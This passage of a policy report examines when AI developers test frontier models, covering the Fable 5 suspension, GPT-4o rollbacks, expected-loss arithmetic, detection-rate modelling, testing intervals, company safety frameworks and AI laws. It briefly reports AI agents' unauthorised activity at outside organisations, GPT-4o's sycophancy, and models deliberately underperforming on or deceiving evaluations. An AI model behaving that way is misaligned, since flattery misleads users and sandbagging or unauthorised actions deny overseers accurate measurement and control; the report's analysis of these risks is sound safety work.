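Anthropic disagreed with the order. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that less capable models could find the same weaknesses, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. That figure is the number of people who could use the model, and few of them may have depended on it. After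 only three days, few companies could have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The same order a year later would have been much more disruptive.

Neither statement includes a figure for lost revenue, but users faced some drawbacks even after access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so users still got an answer.

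This case also shows how much the difficulty of a correction depends on preparation. If Anthropic had already been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving its American customers. Building that ability would have been expensive and intrusive, and few people would have thought it worthwhile before the order. The company had prepared for a different problem by doubling its safeguards staff in the month before launch. It also required 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could study attacks, a policy it said carried "real costs" with customers.

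### Published weights

OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, because both models ran on computers that the companies controlled or could cut off. A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the download page, release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't remove the copies people already have. Those people can run the model offline and share it with others. A court could ban distribution of the weights, which would probably deter businesses but not a criminal who already has a copy.

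A developer can't recall the copies of an open model that people already have, though it could offer them the earlier version again. Paul Roetzer went further after the GPT-4o rollback, when the Marketing AI Institute quoted him as saying that a company can't roll back an open model at all. For most faults, a corrected version would still do a lot of good. If an open model had become as sycophantic as GPT-4o did, many users would have been glad to replace it. But a corrected version wouldn't help when people want the fault, as someone planning a cyberattack would if a model's safeguards were weak.

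Developers therefore have to make any correction that matters for safety before they publish the weights. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed its own open-weight model for the second time in four weeks because it wanted more time to review high-risk areas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. The model came out in early August. OpenAI probably lost some attention, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K2 model in the same week as the delay, but discovering a dangerous ability a month after publication would have been much worse.

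Some users like open models because nobody can recall them. If GPT-4o had been an open model, its fans could have kept it. Foreign companies lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days because of an American order, which would not have happened if they had used an open model. Revocable access protects the public from a bad model, but it also exposes customers to the decisions of the developer and its government. Customers can reduce this risk by keeping their software compatible with a second model, but the public has no equivalent protection from a dangerous model once people have copied it.

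Suspending Fable 5 can't take an ability away from people who already have copies of another model with the same ability. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could find the same software weaknesses, and Moonshot has published the weights of other Kimi models. The suspension would have achieved much more if only Fable 5 had had the ability. Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer doesn't choose when it happens and may not know that it has.

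### Why these corrections were fairly cheap

Models that ran on the developer's own service were easier to correct late than the dilemma seems to predict, most likely because customers nearly always had an alternative.

| Case | Length of the interruption | What customers could use meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About a day to restore the old version | The old version |
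| GPT-4o's removal, August 2025 | Days, for paying subscribers | GPT-5 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 19 days | Anthropic's other models |
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Models already on sale |
| OpenAI's autumn pause, 2026 | About six days | Models already on sale |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from September 2026 | Nearly two months until a replacement | GPT-6 Astra |

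An AI company usually keeps its previous model running, and a user can switch to it by choosing another name from a menu. A city that decided against cars in 1960 had no such alternative, because nobody had kept its earlier railway running. One version of a model is therefore unusually easy to give up, but a whole line of models is not, and none of these companies considered giving one up.

These corrections also came early. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and the faulty GPT-4o update for about the same time, while GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't been released at all. No developer in these cases withdrew a well-established model because it was unsafe. The nearest case is GPT-4o's removal in August 2025, and users got that model back. The dilemma concerns established technologies, so the easiest corrections here are weak evidence against it.

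Some of the burden also fell on people outside the companies. Restoring the old GPT-4o didn't help anyone who had already acted on the updated version's bad advice. OpenAI's pauses protected other organisations from later attacks but didn't undo the attacks that had prompted them. After the summer, the company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the time those organisations spent checking their systems doesn't appear in any estimate of what the pauses cost. Security researchers now lose time to Astra's and Fable 5's filters, even though they were the most likely to use the models' abilities for defence.

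A company that paused in 2026 may have lost less ground to rivals than usual. OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with security incidents, and the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown, so a pause by one was less likely to help the other. At other times, the risk of falling behind has seemed large enough to stop companies from promising to pause. Anthropic withdrew such a pledge in February. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because he wanted to keep its lead over China. OpenAI might have found it much harder to give up two months if a Chinese developer had been only a few weeks behind.

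The public cases are probably not a fair sample either, because a developer is more likely to act on a bad result when the fix is easy. Suppose ten bad results would take one, two, three and so on up to ten weeks to fix, and the developer fixes only those that take three weeks or less. Outsiders would see three corrections with an average delay of two weeks, although the average for all ten would be five and a half. They would conclude that correcting a model is easy, because they would not see that the developer had left alone the seven faults that would have taken longest to fix.

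Some easy corrections also stay private, because a company can postpone an unannounced release without telling anyone. Counting these would make corrections look easier on average, but it would not show how many faults the company had decided to accept. OpenAI has promised to respond to unacceptable safety risks, "including by slowing or stopping" development, but it judges for itself what is unacceptable, and companies usually don't announce that they have accepted a risk. Users complained so loudly about the GPT-4o update that OpenAI published an explanation, which revealed that it had released the update despite its expert testers' doubts. If the update had been slightly less flattering, it might have stayed in place without anyone outside the company hearing about those doubts.

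## Can the best time to test be calculated?

As a model approaches release, tests of it usually get better and corrections usually get more expensive. A developer that could quantify both trends could calculate when to test. The arithmetic is easy, but most of the numbers are guesses. An invented example shows which guesses matter most.

### The expected loss from one test

Suppose a developer tests a model at one stage, acts if the result is positive and otherwise carries on. Its expected loss, meaning the average loss over many such decisions, is

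expected loss = p[s(C + h) + (1 − s)H] + (1 − p)fC

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, s is the chance that the test catches a dangerous model, and f is the chance of a false alarm about a safe one. C is the cost of acting on a positive result, h is the harm done before the developer detects the danger, and H is the full harm if the developer never detects it. The loss from a dangerous model is C + h if the test catches it and H if the test misses it. The loss from a safe model is C after a false alarm and zero otherwise.

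In the example, one model in ten is dangerous (p = 0.1) and the full harm is 100. The unit could be a million or a billion dollars, as long as it is the same for every cost.

| Choice | s | f | C | h | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | | | | | 10 |
| Act early without a test | | | 12 | | 12 |
| Early test | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12 | 0 | 7.96 |
| Pre-release test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 6.40 |
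| Post-release evidence | 0.99 | 0.01 | 60 | 30 | 9.55 |

With the pre-release test, the average loss from a dangerous model is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37. One model in ten is dangerous, so dangerous models add 3.70 to the overall average. The average loss from a safe model is 0.1 × 30 = 3, and nine in ten are safe, so safe models add 2.70. The total is 6.40, the lowest in the table.

Rearranging the formula shows why the other stages do worse. Acting on a test beats never acting only if

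p × s × (H − C − h) > (1 − p) × f × C

The left side is the average saving from the dangerous models the test catches, and the right side is the average waste on false alarms. The early test saves 5.28 and wastes 3.24. Post-release evidence wastes only 0.54, because it is almost always right, but it saves only 0.99. By the time it arrives, the harm already done and the cost of a remedy add up to 90 of the 100 the developer wanted to avoid. The example shows both halves of the Collingridge dilemma, and the best compromise in it is to test just before release.

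That result depends on the invented costs. The early test would be the better of the two if acting on a finished model cost more than about 39 instead of 30, or if acting early cost less than about 7 instead of 12.

### Preparing instead of acting

A developer can also test at both stages and respond differently to each result. In the example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the early test flags 60 of them. It also wrongly flags 270 of the 900 safe models, so only 60 of the 330 flagged models, or about 18%, are dangerous.

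After an early alarm, acting at once costs 12. Waiting for the pre-release test costs 9.18 on average, because most alarms are false and the developer then usually has no further cost. The developer can also prepare. Suppose that spending 4 on things like building filters or keeping an older model ready for customers cuts the cost of acting before release from 30 to 10. The average cost after an alarm is then 8.27.

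If the developer prepares only after an early alarm, its expected loss over all models is 6.10, slightly lower than the 6.40 from the pre-release test alone. The expected loss is 6.80 if it prepares for every model and 7.33 if it acts fully on both tests. Acting fully on both tests lets 4% of dangerous models through instead of 10%, but it stops 37% of safe models instead of 10%.

These figures assume that the two tests are independent given whether the model is dangerous, so the late test is just as likely to catch a dangerous model if the early test missed it. Real tests may miss the same dangerous models, for example if the same team uses the same weak tools both times. If the late test caught every dangerous model that the early test caught, and some others, acting on both would let 10% of dangerous models through, the same as using the late test alone.

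A false-alarm rate of 0.3 is plausible for the early test because most early alarms would come from a forecast or a precursor ability, and developers have to set a low threshold for these to catch many dangerous models. A stricter alarm would go off only when the checkpoint demonstrates the dangerous ability. It would have fewer false alarms, since such a checkpoint rarely turns into a harmless finished model. With s = 0.3 and f = 0.02, for example, about 63% of its alarms would be real. Acting fully on that alarm, and later on the pre-release test, costs 5.81, less than any option above. It therefore seems sensible for a developer to prepare when an early warning is weak and to stop when a checkpoint demonstrates the dangerous ability.

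The ranking also depends on the size of the harm. The next table uses the original early test and changes only the size of the harm.

| Strategy | H = 50 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | 5 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Act early without a test | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Act on the pre-release test only | 5.90 | 6.40 | 15.40 | 25.40 |
| Prepare after an early alarm, then act on the pre-release test | 5.60 | 6.10 | 15.10 | 25.10 |
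| Act fully on both tests | 7.13 | 7.33 | 10.93 | 14.93 |

When the possible harm is small, the test results aren't worth acting on. When it is very large, the few dangerous models that the tests miss account for most of the total loss, and changing the plan without testing minimizes that loss. (The table optimistically assumes that acting early removes all of the danger.) Between these extremes, a second chance to catch a dangerous model is worth many false alarms.

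### The value of not committing yet

Waiting for a better test made more sense than acting at once because the developer could still change its mind. Economists' general account of this began with a problem about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it untouched. Because development is irreversible, only leaving the area alone keeps both choices open. Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year.

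The gain from keeping the choice open is now called quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the decision-maker can expect to learn something in the meantime. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about average results should count it.

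Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step in AI. Suppose that publishing is worth 12, and that the model again has a 10% chance of being dangerous, with a harm of 100. Publishing now is worth 12 − 10 = 2 on average, so a developer using an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would publish.

Suppose the developer could first offer the model through its own service for six months. The delay reduces the benefit of publishing from 12 to 9, but by the end the developer knows whether the model is dangerous. Nine times in ten it publishes and gains 9. Otherwise it keeps the weights and gains nothing, so waiting is worth 8.1 on average. If the six months provide only a test as good as the pre-release test above, waiting is still worth about 6.4. Publishing at once would be the better choice only if the delay removed most of the benefit.

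The example assumes that the service does no harm during the six months and that the developer learns something from it. The second assumption is doubtful for rare catastrophes, since a year without one barely changes the estimated odds. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, the wait has no option value and the developer has lost 3. Delay also causes irreversible losses, because nobody can go back and help the people who would have used the model sooner.

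Arrow and Fisher's argument also applies before release. Training a model is partly irreversible because it creates weights that someone could steal, so a forecast made before training has some option value that a test of the finished model lacks. Many choices in AI are also matters of degree, such as how many people get access. *Information and the concept of option value*, a later analysis, found that some of the theory's conclusions change when people can choose how much to develop, not just whether to.

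### When models outgrow their tests

The expected-loss formula gives each stage a fixed chance s of catching a dangerous model. In practice that chance depends on how dangerous the model is and whether anyone has written tests for that level of danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this dependence.

They place all dangers on a single scale, y. At time t, the best AI system has a true level of danger y_t, which nobody sees directly. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which the system passes a test. The function r(y), the test sensitivity, describes how well the tests cover each level. The tests can miss a danger but never report one that isn't there, so ŷ is a lower bound. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

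F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

For y to be the highest level passed, the system has to pass the test at y and fail every test above it, so the probability density at y is r(y) × F(y). The logarithm of F therefore grows at the rate r(y), and integrating gives the formula. Each stretch of the scale between y and the system's true level is another opportunity to catch the system, and the chance that all of them miss shrinks exponentially.

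If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of missing a system that is d units past a danger threshold is e^(−kd). The estimate is about 1/k too low on average.

Bova and colleagues then worked through some illustrative cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per step. With strong tests, the testers notice the crossing after half a step on average. With tests a quarter as sensitive, they take 1.5 steps, and there is a chance of just under 0.1 that they still haven't noticed when danger reaches 10. (These results correspond to k = 2 and k = 0.5.)

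The weak tests do fairly well because they cover the whole scale. The researchers next let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if testers ran out of money for harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises from almost nothing to around 0.1 for the strong tests, and from just under 0.1 to 0.4 for the weak ones (e^(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) is about 0.41). If the threshold is above level 6, the chance is over 80% for both. The average lag for the weak tests improves from 1.5 steps to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out undetected crossings, which are now far more common.

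So s in the earlier example depends on how far a system is past the threshold. With k = 0.5, the tests catch a system one unit past it only 39% of the time, but a system five units past it 92% of the time. A developer might measure s = 0.9 on clearly dangerous systems and wrongly apply it to one that has only just become dangerous. The developer would most like to catch that borderline system, because it comes first.

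In the simulations, testers who spend their whole budget on dangers close to the current frontier produce estimates that fall further behind each time. Those who spend it all on one distant threshold don't see the trend approaching it and may set the threshold too high. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the budget between the two. They add that starting late is expensive, because testers have to do more work in less time and know less about where to aim.

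Zero Energy, a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, shows how quickly a hard test can be used up. It simulates the computer network of a fictional research company. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the institute used it. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that Astra could do the same to a well-defended company. But the institute now has no room left on that test to measure stronger models, and it described its findings as a minimum estimate of the two Astra models' abilities.

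Bova and colleagues' model has serious limits, most of which they acknowledge. It assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so it can't be used to weigh caution against waste. It puts dangers in a single order, although hacking skill and knowledge of pathogens may grow separately. They tried to relate the model to published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that real test sensitivities are hard to infer. If capable systems deliberately underperform, sensitivity falls where danger is highest, so the estimates look accurate until shortly before they fail.

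### How often to test

The lags in that model are measured in steps of AI progress, and a step can take a year or a month. To convert steps into dates, a developer needs to know how fast abilities grow. If an ability doubles every D months and the developer tests every T months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between tests. With a doubling time of four months, it grows 2.8-fold between half-yearly tests and 1.2-fold between monthly ones.

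The best-known estimates of doubling time are for METR's 50% time horizon. In January METR (2026) published three, which differ mainly in where the trend starts.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in three months | Growth in one month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
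| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 4.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.3-fold |

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, it was 109 days with METR's older set of tasks and 89 with the newer set. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. This matters less for the doubling time, because an error that stretches every horizon by the same proportion doesn't change it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time hardly changed.

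A bigger worry is that the rate itself is changing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026, in Spanish) covers METR's 5 November report on its investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, but was very unsure of that share.

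If a four-month doubling time shrank in proportion to the speed-up METR measured, it would become two months, and an ability would grow 8-fold between half-yearly tests. The plausible range of speed-ups gives growth of about 4-fold to 23-fold. This conversion is rough because METR measured the speed-up on a benchmark index, not on time horizons. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Still, a fixed testing calendar is risky when the speed is this uncertain. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November, such speed-ups could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and develop safeguards.

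Records of real work give mixed evidence about how fast AI agents are improving. Naam's comparison with company data pointed to much slower growth than the METR chart implies. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. In March they had managed only 23% on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam looked at an 80% success rate and a shorter period, so both could be right. The low success rate is often the relevant one for timing tests, because an attacker who can try ten times doesn't need a reliable tool.

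None of these doubling times measures danger directly, and Fithian found that equal multiples of a time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. A developer would do better to estimate a doubling time for each dangerous ability from its own models.

The best interval also depends on what testing costs. Let K be the cost of one round of tests, λ the monthly chance that the developer's models become dangerous, and L the loss for each month that nobody notices. On average the change happens halfway between two tests, so the cost per month is K/T + λLT/2. This is lowest when

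T = √(2K / λL)

With K = 0.2, λ = 2% and L = 10, the best interval is about six weeks, at a cost of 0.28 a month. Half-yearly tests would cost 0.63. The square root reduces the effect of errors, so a developer whose estimate of λL is four times too low would test half as often as it should. The formula assumes that a test always catches the danger and that L stays constant. Both assumptions make the calculated interval longer than a careful developer would choose.

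Practical limits set a minimum time between evaluations. METR says on its time horizons page that one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check the runs for cheating. At that speed, testing a single model every month would take up to half of a team's time.

### The numbers nobody has

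Developers can estimate C and K from their own accounts, and they can sometimes estimate growth. The other inputs are much harder.

The test's sensitivity s, the share of dangerous models that it catches, is hard to estimate because few models are known to be dangerous. The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate because a developer who acts on an alarm prevents any harm that would have shown the alarm was real. Unless somebody keeps studying the model under containment, the developer never finds out which alarms were false.

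People disagree widely about p. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article also reports that most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely a few years away, and that many others dispute the premises. These opinions are about the whole industry, while p is about one model, but people who hold them would choose a higher or lower p accordingly.

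With H fixed at 100 and the original early test, the cheapest of the strategies above changes four times as p rises.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cheapest strategy |
| --- | --- |
| Below 4.5% | Never act |
| 4.5% to 6.7% | Act on the pre-release test only |
| 6.7% to 20% | Prepare after an early alarm, then act on the pre-release test |
| 20% to 39% | Always prepare, then act on the pre-release test |
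| Above 39% | Act early without a test |

Two reasonable people could agree on every number except p and still end up in different rows of the table. A developer that wanted to justify a launch could choose a p of 4%. H is no easier to estimate, because there are no past cases of the worst outcomes to base an estimate on, and an extreme value of H outweighs everything else in the formula.

Collingridge would probably have raised a more basic objection. The formula requires someone to name a harm before giving it a probability, but his information problem was that people can't foresee which harms to name. If the royal commission of 1905 had calculated an expected loss for the motor car, it would have included dust in H and left out smog, and estimating p more carefully would not have corrected the omission.

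Collingridge preferred corrigible decisions, and the example supports him. With a correction cost of 30, the pre-release test beats both never acting and acting early without a test when p is between 4.5% and 26%. If the developer already has monitoring and fallback arrangements that cut that cost to 10, the range widens to between 1.2% and 61%, and most people who disagree about p could then agree on what to do. Paying 4 for these arrangements on every model would raise the lower limit to about 6%, but a developer can use the same ones for many models.

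Easy correction also helps against harms that nobody listed, provided someone notices them in time. It can't help much after a developer publishes a model's weights. In the formula, the loss from a problem that is caught then rises towards H, so even a perfect test prevents almost none of it.

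## When do developers and laws require tests?

In 2023 and 2024 the leading AI companies published rules for how often to test their models. They measured the intervals mainly in effective compute, and have since replaced these rules with looser ones. This also affects the law, because several governments now expect companies to follow their own rules.

### Tests tied to effective compute

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework for managing severe risks from their models. In its framework, each company names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt, and explains how it will check whether a model is near one.

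The first frameworks tied testing to effective compute. Anthropic's September 2023 framework required tests after every fourfold increase or every three months, according to the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

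Suppose a developer last tested a model trained with 10^25 operations and is now training one with 10^26.5, about 32 times as many. It tests a checkpoint each time the new model's compute reaches the next multiple of the old model's, and tests the final model when training ends.

| Test after every | When tests fall due during the run | Months between tests if effective compute grows 9-fold a year | Months between tests if it grows 81-fold a year |
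| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling (OpenAI, 2023) | After 6%, 13%, 25% and 51% of the training | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Fourfold increase (Anthropic, 2023) | After 13% and 51% | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Sixfold increase (Google DeepMind, 2024) | After 19% | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The growth rates come from an example in Anthropic's policy. If a company triples its computing power in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 9-fold. If progress then doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year, as much as it would have grown in two years before.

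The last two columns show the main advantage of a compute trigger, which is that tests happen sooner when progress speeds up, without anyone rewriting the rule. But if the developer underestimates the compute equivalent of a better training method, the next test comes too late. Post-training can also greatly improve a model's abilities with relatively little compute, which is probably why Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a time limit.

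Anthropic's first policy also called for a buffer to allow for growth between tests. A model passed only if it would stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute. Since tests were due at every fourfold increase, this left a factor of 1.5 to cover weaknesses in the tests. If elicitation fell short by the equivalent of more than 1.5 times the compute, a model could cross the threshold before its next test. That margin is thin, given how much some models' scores have risen with better tools.

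Anthropic also couldn't show that it had this buffer. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

Anthropic also struggled to meet the three-month limit. It finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to improve their elicitation, and some tests still lacked basic techniques such as giving the model several attempts. The company concluded that testing so often left its teams too little time to test well, and in October 2024 it extended the limit to six months. A round of tests took more work than Anthropic had assumed, so the formula for the best testing interval gives a longer interval.

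### What the companies do now

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026, and the July version sets a schedule for reports rather than for tests. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It still describes its tests of each new model in a system card.

Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between Risk Reports in two cases. The first is when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly. The second is when it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour or automated research. In the second case, it has 30 days from that decision to publish, and the decision may come well after staff begin using the model.

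Testing on a fixed schedule works less well than a compute trigger when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, it triples in six months, which is within the old fourfold interval. At 81-fold a year, it grows 9-fold in the same time. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up, which suggests that the second rate could be closer to the truth, although METR did not measure compute. The extra analyses should make up for some of this, since they depend on a model's abilities rather than the date, but Anthropic has to test a model to notice that its abilities have jumped.

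The February rewrite also dropped Anthropic's best-known promise. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level.

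Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
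- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. A pause would set Anthropic back the most in that situation, and may also be most needed then. The company argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument has some merit, but every other developer can reason the same way about its own rivals, and if they all do, none will pause.

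An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The old pledge was therefore weaker than many people believed. It was still useful, because outsiders can more easily see a company give up an explicit pledge than depart from a rule that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

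Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it has slowed its development of new models without any rule requiring it to. The Tahiti Infos report *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* describes a six-week delay that the company plans to keep in place until January. Chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic would then extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress, and that no incident had prompted it.

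Both promises depend on the definition of a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if overall progress in AI runs at double its earlier rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. METR's central estimate of a twofold speed-up is close to that threshold, but METR warned that its figures might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met. It has revised the definition twice since February and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

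In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework around kinds of deployment instead of amounts of compute. The framework covers new frontier models that the company plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them, and major changes in how people can use an existing model. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have them during development. That rule has a weakness, because it protects development only after OpenAI decides that a model is Critical. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical only two days before the model's release began.

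In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold target with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. It sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, which are meant to catch a model before it could cross that level between tests. In September 2025, it extended its pre-release safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

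All three companies also decide for themselves when outsiders should test a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind bring in external evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

This wording is typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

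A low score doesn't prove that a company behaves badly, since the researchers assessed documents, not conduct. The criteria were also demanding for a young industry. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so most could do better by copying what others already do. Anthropic received its leading score before it dropped the pledge to pause.

### Which training runs get the fuller tests

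Large developers start many training runs and can't examine all of them closely. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, explains how member companies may choose which ones to examine.

Some developers set a minimum number of computing operations and do not run these assessments on models below it, unless a model is specialised in something worrying, such as biological sequences. Above the minimum, staff look for signs of a large jump by considering whether the model is a planned launch in the company's top series, whether its design or algorithms have improved significantly, what types of input and output it handles, and how much compute it needs. They usually skip the fuller tests if they expect the model to stay well below the frontier on broad measures. If they are unsure, because training plans may change, they assess it.

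During training, developers can watch for early signs with quick automated benchmarks. A result far above the usual pattern calls for a closer look. The Forum adds that a surprisingly low result may too, since the test could be broken or the model could be underperforming deliberately.

| Assessment | What it involves | Time or effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with earlier models | Mostly automated benchmarks | A few days |
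| Bottleneck test | Checks for a specific skill that experts think an attacker lacks | A few days to two weeks, or longer if the results raise concerns |
| Threat simulation | People or agents carry out much of a harmful plan with safe substitutes | Too much to repeat for every model |

Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires wide access, so the Forum thinks developers can deal with it closer to release. It recommends looking earlier at model abilities that could cause harm before release, such as acting autonomously, deceiving evaluators, or helping a sophisticated adversary who steals the weights.

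The screening step is weaker because it relies on a forecast, and early forecasts tend to be too low. A rule based on compute alone might have exempted from further testing all the small models that became so good at mathematics between 2022 and 2026. The Forum itself cautions that nobody can yet reliably predict how higher benchmark scores will translate into real ability.

### What the laws require

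Four laws now affect the timing of tests. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. The other three are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315.

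| Law | What triggers an assessment | What must follow a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Crossing the compute limit creates a duty to evaluate. Signatories also choose points during development for lighter tests, and complete a full assessment before release | Signatories may continue with development, release or use only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Releasing a new or substantially changed model, for which the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments. For internal use, a summary to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
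| New York, RAISE Act | Mostly the developer's own framework. A serious safety incident triggers a report to the state within 72 hours | Whatever the framework promises |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The passing of a year, after which an independent auditor checks compliance | The audit concerns the developer's compliance and not the safety of a particular model |

The European rules apply earliest in development. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute limit, so the process can begin while the model is still being planned. The Code's trigger points are also the closest current equivalent to the early compute intervals. Signatories can define these trigger points by time, compute, stage of development or level of access, but must justify their choice. Charnock and colleagues add that the Code requires qualified independent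 evaluators. But signatories still make the initial decision about whether a risk is acceptable.

California enforces the frameworks that developers write for themselves. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of a fine by committing to less. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

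Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin complained that the framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, the state can enforce only the weaker of the company's two sets of promises. Anthropic says it keeps them separate so that its main policy can concentrate on the most catastrophic risks.

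None of the four regimes requires developers to test a model at fixed intervals of compute or months during training. Their firmest deadlines are tied to release or recur on a calendar schedule, which leaves testing in the middle of a training run up to the developer.

### Proposals for earlier and longer tests

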